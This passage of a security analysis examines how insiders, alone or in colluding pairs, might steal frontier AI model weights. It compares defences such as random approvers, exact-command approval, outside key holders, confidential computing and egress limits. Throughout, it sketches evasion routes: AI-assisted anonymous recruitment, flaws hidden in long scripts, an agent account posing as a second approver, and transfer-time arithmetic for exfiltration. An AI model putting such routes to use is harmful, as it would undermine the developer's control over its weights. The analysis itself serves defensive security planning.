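People who agree to cheat together may also cheat more than they would alone. Andrighetto and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by Weisel and Shalvi in which two people rolled dice one after the other and earned money if they reported the same number. Honest pairs would match one time in six. Participants reported matches far more often and lied more than people who did a similar task alone.

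Neither player in that experiment could gain by betraying the other, whereas a thief usually can. Andrighetto and colleagues use the term "villain's dilemma" for the problem that someone who needs a dishonest partner has to rely on a person who has shown a willingness to cheat. They tested it by putting participants in fixed groups of six for 30 rounds, in which partners could cheat the experimenter together but had a reason to double-cross each other. In some groups, participants saw only their current partner's previous reports. In a second set, they could also identify that partner and learn how he behaved over time. In a third, everyone could see the previous reports of all group members.

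Public information about people's actions helped them cheat together, while more limited information led them to betray each other and cooperate poorly. Participants who had been more dishonest in earlier individual tasks were less trustworthy partners. Whether people cheated more in pairs than alone varied with how much information they had, their role and the round.

This favours the developer, because employees do not publish a record of their past dishonesty. An insider looking for a partner is in a position more like that of the groups with limited information, and the colleagues most willing to join her may also be the most likely to betray her. However, colleagues may have known each other for years, whereas the laboratory participants learned about each other only through the game.

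Criminals have ways of building trust that a laboratory game leaves out. The sociologist Diego Gambetta, whose work inspired the experiment, points out that they can exchange compromising information, so that each can ruin the other. An approval system may create some of this mutual leverage automatically, because it records one partner's name on the request and the other's on the approval. After the theft, neither can easily expose the other without drawing attention to their own part.

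The approver is less exposed than the requester, however. He can claim that the requester deceived him with a request that looked genuine, and this may be impossible to disprove. He needs no technical skill, does not have to touch the weights, and can finish his part in a minute. This probably makes him easier to recruit than an accomplice who has to stay for the whole job, as a second person would under the Air Force's rules for nuclear weapons or at RAND's SL5.

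The partners also don't have to divide copied weights as they would stolen gold. Each can keep a complete copy, which removes a common reason to quarrel. But each can then sell or publish the weights without the other's consent, and a mistake by one could lead investigators to both.

### What AI adds

None of these experiments gave participants an AI system to help them collude, so the effect of AI has to be inferred from other evidence. The most plausible effect is that conspiracies need fewer people. Two insiders can authorize access to the weights, but they may still have to move terabytes of data past the company's monitoring. If neither knows how, they need an expert. AISI's tests suggest that advanced models can supply much of this expertise, although no security team was monitoring the simulated networks.

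Suppose that only 10 of the 200 people with access have the necessary skills. Of the 19,900 possible pairs, 1,945 include at least one of those 10 and are therefore capable. If an AI model can supply the skills, every pair is capable. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of being willing, the expected number of capable pairs in which both people are willing rises from about 0.2 without AI to about 2 with it.

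The effect on recruitment could be just as large. An insider who needs both an approver and a separate expert has to find two people willing to help. If each search has a one-in-seven chance of succeeding before anyone reports her, the chance that both succeed is one in 49, or about 2 per cent. If a model replaces the expert, she needs only the approver, and her chance rises to about 14 per cent. Both examples assume that the model is as useful as a skilled colleague who knows the company's systems, which no published test has established.

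AI could also change how an insider looks for a partner. She might use it to search colleagues' messages for signs of debt or resentment, or to rehearse a difficult conversation. It could also let her approach people anonymously, by posing as a recruiter and corresponding convincingly with many of them at once. In the earlier calculation, the first report ended her search because it named her. If a report leads only to a false identity, she can keep going. If each person has a 5 per cent chance of agreeing, 20 anonymous approaches give her a 64 per cent chance that at least one will. The company would also be more likely to notice, since 20 approaches would probably produce several reports, and employees who know that such offers are circulating may examine the next unusual request more closely.

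Once the pair have approval, a model might find them an unmonitored connection or write software that makes a large transfer look like routine traffic. But it cannot get data out faster than an egress limit allows unless the pair can also change the system that enforces the limit, and that may require the consent of people outside the conspiracy.

AI could sometimes remove the need for a human partner. Developers increasingly let AI agents do engineering work, and an agent may have its own account. If an engineer can approve an access request filed by an agent she directs, or have the agent approve hers, the system will record two parties although only one person has made a decision. She does not need to recruit or pay an accomplice. Requiring two separate accounts does not prevent this, so the developer has to trace each account to the person who controls it.

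Handing the work to an agent might also make people more willing to take part. Someone who would never write a false justification might ask an agent to "get this approved" and not read what it writes. Two colleagues could each tell themselves that the model, or the other person, was responsible. This is conjecture, and some people might be less willing, since a written instruction to an AI system is harder to deny than a private conversation.

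An insider who uses AI still risks betrayal if the theft involves a second person. Suppose she works with an approver and an expert, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of giving her away before the theft. The chance that at least one of them does so is 19 per cent. Replacing the expert with an AI model reduces it to 10 per cent, provided that no record of what she asks the model exposes her.

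How soon one partner reports the other matters more for weights than it did for gold. A partner who goes to the security team before the copying starts can prevent the theft. If he confesses 16 months later, as Ager did, he may help convict the thief, but other people will still have the weights.

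## Measures that strengthen the rule or replace it

A developer worried about these insiders can change how its staff approve access, or it can set up its systems so that even approved employees never hold the weights. Changing the approval rules takes little new technology, but determined colleagues working together can sometimes satisfy the new rules too. Preventing employees from holding the weights protects better against both a lone insider with AI and a colluding pair, but it requires new hardware and slows research.

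### Random approvers from another team

The system can pick an approver at random from outside the requester's team after she files the request. If she has recruited one of 199 candidates, the system will rarely pick that person.

If approvers are drawn at random, an insider must not be able to repeat the draw until it selects her partner. If she can withdraw a request and file it again, 50 attempts give her a 22 per cent chance of drawing her partner at least once. The system should therefore keep the same approver for any similar request and report frequent withdrawals to security staff. A fixed rota is weaker than a random draw because she can look up her partner's shift and wait for it.

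Random assignment protects less against a single insider who uses AI. It stops her from tailoring a request to a particular colleague or taking over his account in advance, but a false story that would convince one honest approver will probably convince another. An approver from a distant team may be easier to deceive, because he does not know which copies the project needs. The developer could limit the draw to ten people who understand the work, but if an insider has an accomplice among them, his chance of selection rises to 10 per cent. The developer could also have the requester's manager confirm the task and a randomly chosen person from outside the team approve the request.

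The main drawback of random assignment is interruption, though an outsider also needs time to learn what the request is about. Anthropic does not report using it.

### A third person for bulk copying

Most work with a model does not need a full copy of the weights, so a developer can require more approvers for full copies without slowing other work. RAND's SL3 requires several approvers for a full copy, including an executive.

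Requiring a requester and two approvers, rather than one, reduces the chance that enough employees are willing to steal the weights, but the size of the reduction depends on how common such employees are. Two hundred employees can form 1,313,400 different groups of three. If each employee independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of being willing, the expected number of fully willing groups is 0.0013, compared with 0.02 willing pairs. If the chance is 1 per cent, the expected numbers are 1.3 groups and 2 pairs, so the third person adds little. A larger quorum therefore works best at a company where dishonesty is already rare, and worst during a bitter dispute that affects many employees at once.

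Another approver helps against a lone insider only if they check something the first did not. One approver could compare the request with the project records while the other confirms the destination with the team that runs the servers. This would take little time overall because full copies are rare. Anthropic reports using one second party for access to weights and does not mention a larger group for full copies.

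### Approving the exact command

If an approver agrees only to a purpose, such as moving a model to new servers, he cannot control what the engineer does once she has access. He has more control if he approves the exact command. The engineer submits the program she wants to run, with the files and the destination, and the system runs exactly that. She never receives general access to the weights, so she cannot make a truthful request and then use the access to steal a copy.

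Even when a second person must approve each command, an engineer could use a capable model to write a long script in which the harmful line looks routine, and reviewers miss many planted flaws. The developer can reduce this risk by offering a short list of tested tools, so that the requester only fills in which model to copy and where to send it. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* prohibits interactive coding on the isolated systems that hold the weights, which it calls Weight Enclaves, and requires all code to be tested and cryptographically signed before anyone can use it there.

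If a request must include the exact command, a colluding approver can no longer claim that the requester did something different from what he approved, because the record contains the command. This makes colluding riskier for him and may make him harder to recruit, although he will still accept a harmful command as readily as a false purpose. Anthropic requires a justification for access but does not report requiring the exact command.

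### Waiting periods and separate watchers

A waiting period gives people who neither made nor approved a request a chance to stop it. Once a copy of the weights is approved, the system notifies a list of watchers, waits a day and cancels the copy if any of them objects. RAND proposes such a delay for changes to the code that controls access to the weights, and a developer could apply it to full copies too. If ten people receive the notice and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of recognising a problem, the chance that at least one does is 65 per cent. The delay also gives an employee time to discover that an intruder has filed a request from her account.

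A delay is useless if the watchers receive 200 notices a day and read none of them. An insider could use AI to generate dozens of harmless changes and hide a harmful one among them. Planned copies can wait a day with little disruption, but urgent repairs need emergency access.

Watchers also need records that neither the requester nor the approver can alter. At SL4, RAND calls for hardware to protect the logs, such as a data diode, which is a one-way link, leading to a separate network. Someone who controls the servers that hold the weights then cannot erase an entry. If a separate group watches this network, two colluding engineers need either a third accomplice or a way to make the theft look normal. RAND makes disguising the theft harder by requiring an alert for any communication outside a small set of well-understood activities.

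Decoys may catch an insider whose AI agent searches widely for unguarded paths. A developer can leave a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server and set an alert that triggers when anyone opens it. RAND includes decoys at Security Level 3 (SL3), although it notes that many experts consider them ineffective.

On a fast connection, a thief may finish copying the weights before a watcher reads the alert. Anthropic reports that it monitors access to the weights, uses decoys and keeps central logs that are analysed automatically. It does not mention a waiting period or say whether the watchers are independent of the people who can request access. In May 2025, 5.2 per cent of its employees worked in security or related roles, which gives a rough idea of the staff a whole security programme requires.

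### A key share outside the company

A developer can also store weights so that no one can read them without the consent of someone outside the company, much as ICANN relies on outside volunteers for its recovery key. Two colluding insiders would then have to persuade the outsider too.

If someone outside the company holds a key share, decryption must be impossible without it. In a 2-of-3 arrangement with two shares inside the company, two insiders can combine theirs and bypass the outsider. The developer can prevent this by encrypting the weights file twice, first with a key that it splits among its own staff and then with a key that only outsiders hold. It could give the outer key to two organisations so that a recovery can go ahead if one is unavailable. Neither organisation can read the weights alone, because the inner layer of encryption remains.

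An outsider cannot easily judge whether a project needs a copy, but can check that the company has followed its own procedure. The outsider might phone the approver and a security officer on numbers he already has. This would expose an insider who had taken over the approver's account, and give the security officer a chance to object to a copy that two colluders had arranged.

Using outside key holders protects backups and copies in transit but not weights in use. It also makes the developer dependent on organisations that could refuse a legitimate request, go bankrupt or receive a government order. Anthropic does not report using outside key holders.

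### Fixed interfaces and confidential computing

Under a stricter approach, no person can read the weights. Engineers work through fixed interfaces that accept certain inputs and return certain outputs. For ordinary use, an interface takes text and returns text. For researchers who adjust a trained model, RAND suggests one interface that runs the model forwards on their data and another that runs the training calculation backwards, neither of which returns the weights.

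An interface can leak weights even if it has no command for copying them. RAND gives the example of code that reads a single weight, which someone could run repeatedly to copy the whole model. At a million readings a second, copying a trillion-weight model would take 11.6 days. An engineer who can freely choose how an interface measures the model's errors can also extract the weights. Security staff therefore have to review each interface, and an insider could use AI to look for leaks the reviewers missed.

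Fixed interfaces also fail if an administrator can bypass them and read the server's memory. Confidential computing addresses this by running the model inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the hardware isolates from everything else. The hardware encrypts the environment's memory with keys that the operating system never has (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026). NVIDIA has extended this protection to its GPUs, the processors that run many AI models, and to the links between them.

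Before sending weights to such a machine, the developer needs evidence that the protection is switched on and that the right program is running. Attestation provides this evidence, in roughly the following steps:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret identity key into the chip and issues a certificate that vouches for it.
2. When the machine starts, the chip accepts only firmware (its built-in software) that the manufacturer has signed. The hardware also computes a fingerprint of the software that the machine loads.
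3. The developer's key server sends a new random number. The hardware returns a signed report containing the number and the fingerprint, so nobody can reuse an old report.
4. The key server checks that the signature leads back to the manufacturer, that the firmware version is acceptable, that the protection is on and that the fingerprint matches an approved program.
5. If every check succeeds, the two sides set up an encrypted connection and the key server sends the key to the weights.
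6. The approved program decrypts the weights inside the protected environment and starts to answer requests.

Real systems divide this work among several components. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's design, traces start-up through secure boot, key generation, firewall setup, and attestation. In the system that *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes, software checks the GPU's identity, firmware version, and confidential mode before using it. The GPU then rejects any request from outside the encrypted connection.

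Attestation identifies a program but does not show that it is safe, so an approved program with a flaw that leaks weights will still produce a valid report. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* warns that someone could also combine several permitted operations, each harmless alone, to move data out. Commercial protections generally do not cover physical attacks, so they may not stop a data centre technician who tampers with the machine. Some protections on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs also depend on a trusted environment in the computer's main processor, and a flaw there could expose the GPU. The developer must also trust the manufacturer, because someone with its signing keys could vouch for a fake chip.

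Confidential computing gives power over the weights to whoever approves the programs and controls the key server. An engineer who can add her own program to the approved list can have the hardware decrypt the weights for it. The two-person rule therefore has to cover that list, the key server's settings and the release of keys. This is a better use of the rule than reviewing every access request, because approved programs should change less often, which makes it practical to require several reviewers and a waiting period for each change. RAND proposes reducing the key server's power further by having the protected environment generate the encryption key and never release it.

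In 2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, although the GPU version was not ready for production. Speed now seems a minor obstacle. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a research survey, reports that the encrypted link to the GPU slowed a model with 8 billion parameters by less than 7 per cent and had almost no effect on one with 70 billion. These figures are for running a model, so they do not show how much confidential computing would slow training.

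*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society which areas of AI security mattered most. Confidential computing ranked fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights ranked eighth. For SL5, RAND had proposed a similar module that would run and adjust a model but have no way to output its weights. In 2024, RAND knew of no existing version. Anthropic does not list confidential computing among the ASL-3 measures it describes.

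### Egress limits

Two insiders who get past every approval still have to move the weights out. An egress limit caps how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte. Moving it takes 11.6 days at 1 megabyte a second, or 116 days at a tenth of that speed.

An upload limit restricts two employees with valid approval as much as it restricts an outsider, because it depends on the connection and not on anyone's permission. RAND suggests enforcing the limit with hardware, such as cables of limited capacity, so that nobody can raise it by changing a setting. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argues that such a limit might prevent the weights from being stolen even if an attacker fully controlled the servers. The slower transfer also gives security staff time to notice the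 theft and an accomplice time to confess.

Thieves can make the file smaller. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief will keep only 4 bits (half a byte) of each weight, because models still perform well at that precision. The theft would then take 5.8 days at the faster limit or 58 days at the slower one. Part of a model may also be dangerous on its own, so RAND recommends treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are. On that assumption, the theft would take little more than a day at the faster limit and 11.6 days at the slower one.

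Researchers can work under much tighter limits. RAND suggests letting each approved researcher take out 1 gigabyte a month. At that rate, two colluding researchers would need almost 42 years to remove 1 terabyte, or a little over four years if a tenth of it were enough. But an intruder who controlled all 50 of the accounts that RAND would allow could remove the terabyte in 20 months, or a tenth of it in two. Those accounts could together take out 60 per cent of a terabyte model in a year, far above the total of 1 per cent a year that RAND gives as an example. The developer therefore has to enforce a limit on the total as well as on each person.

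Servers that answer customers need a much higher limit. In *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) estimate very roughly that OpenAI produces 1 terabyte of text a day, about the size of a frontier model. A reader commenting on their work put both the daily output of each data centre and the size of the weights at 1 to 10 terabytes. If these guesses are right, a connection that can carry the answers can also carry a copy of the weights in about a day.

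A thief who used the whole connection would cut customers off, and somebody would notice. Suppose a data centre sends out 1 terabyte of text a day and its limit on outgoing data is 10 per cent higher. Stealing a 1-terabyte model through the spare 0.1 terabytes a day would take ten days, or less if the thief also used capacity that customers left free at night. Compressing the text to a tenth of its size before it leaves would allow the limit to fall to a tenth as well. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* suggests removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers for the same purpose.

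Some of the experts RAND interviewed considered egress limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm that work. The estimates of customer traffic suggest that a tight limit is feasible for a research server that returns short results, but much less so for a data centre that serves the public.

An egress limit does not stop someone from leaving with a portable drive, and one that fits in a pocket can hold several terabytes. Upload limits can slow a theft enough to force attackers to use physical methods, according to a later comment on *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). The developer therefore also needs to disable unused ports, ban personal devices near the servers and search people who leave. Legitimate transfers create a similar risk, because the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires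 any transfer above the limit to travel on encrypted physical media. Two people could accompany the drive while someone else holds the key.

Anthropic introduced preliminary egress limits as part of ASL-3 in May 2025. It has not published the rate, but it expects the limits to become low enough that removing the weights before anyone notices would be very difficult. Setting the limits also required the company to learn how data leaves its systems, which improved its ability to detect attacks.

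### The cost to research

Strict controls are a small burden on people who rarely need the weights but a large one on people who work with them all day. In an online discussion of ASL-3, one participant gave two examples of security that would slow research: having a randomly chosen colleague inspect all the code and commands a researcher runs whenever she works with the weights in a non-basic way, and having no internet connection in the office and the data centre. The participant did not expect stronger physical security to cause much difficulty. The person who had asked for examples agreed that the inspections would greatly reduce efficiency.

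Exact-command approval is practical for copying weights but too slow for most experiments. A researcher who runs 50 commands a day and waits ten minutes for a colleague to inspect each one would spend more than eight hours a day waiting. If a company makes 1,000 full copies of the weights a year and a reviewer spends half an hour on each, the reviews take 500 hours, or about a quarter of one person's working year.

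No developer appears to have published measurements of the delays such controls cause. Anthropic says its stricter rules for code changes have not significantly slowed engineering, but it gives no figures, and those rules are much less demanding than inspecting every command.

Besides replacing research tools that expose the full weights, a developer might have to change where it trains its models. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* confines each Weight Enclave to one building and acknowledges that this could make training one model across several sites infeasible. To limit the disruption, it allows experiments to run elsewhere on the isolated network, under looser rules, if they do not need the weights.

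The table compares the measures on the assumption that the insiders cannot switch them off. Anthropic describes only some of its more than 100 new controls, so "not reported" does not mean Anthropic lacks the measure.

| Measure | One insider with AI | Two colluding insiders | Main cost | Anthropic's reported use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random approver from another team | Weak, because a stranger may believe a false request | Strong if the requester cannot draw again | Interruptions, and approvers who know less about the task | Not reported |
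| Two approvers for full copies | Moderate if they check different facts | Moderate, but weak if many employees are willing | A few hundred hours a year at most | Not reported |
| Approval of the exact command | Strong against misuse after approval, weaker against hidden flaws | Weak, but leaves clearer evidence | Very high for daily research | Not reported |
| Waiting period | Moderate if others read the notice | Moderate if others read the notice | About a day for each copy | Not reported |
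| Protected logs and separate watchers | Detects theft, often too late without an egress limit | Same, and the pair may need a third accomplice | Security staff | Central logs and automated alerts; separate watchers not reported |
| Key share outside the company | Strong for stored copies only | Strong for stored copies only | Slower recovery and dependence on outsiders | Not reported |
| Confidential computing with fixed interfaces | Strong unless approved code leaks | Strong unless the pair can approve code | New hardware and research tools | Not reported |
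| Egress limit | Strong over a network, useless against a carried drive | Same | Less room for customers' and researchers' output | Preliminary limits since May 2025 |
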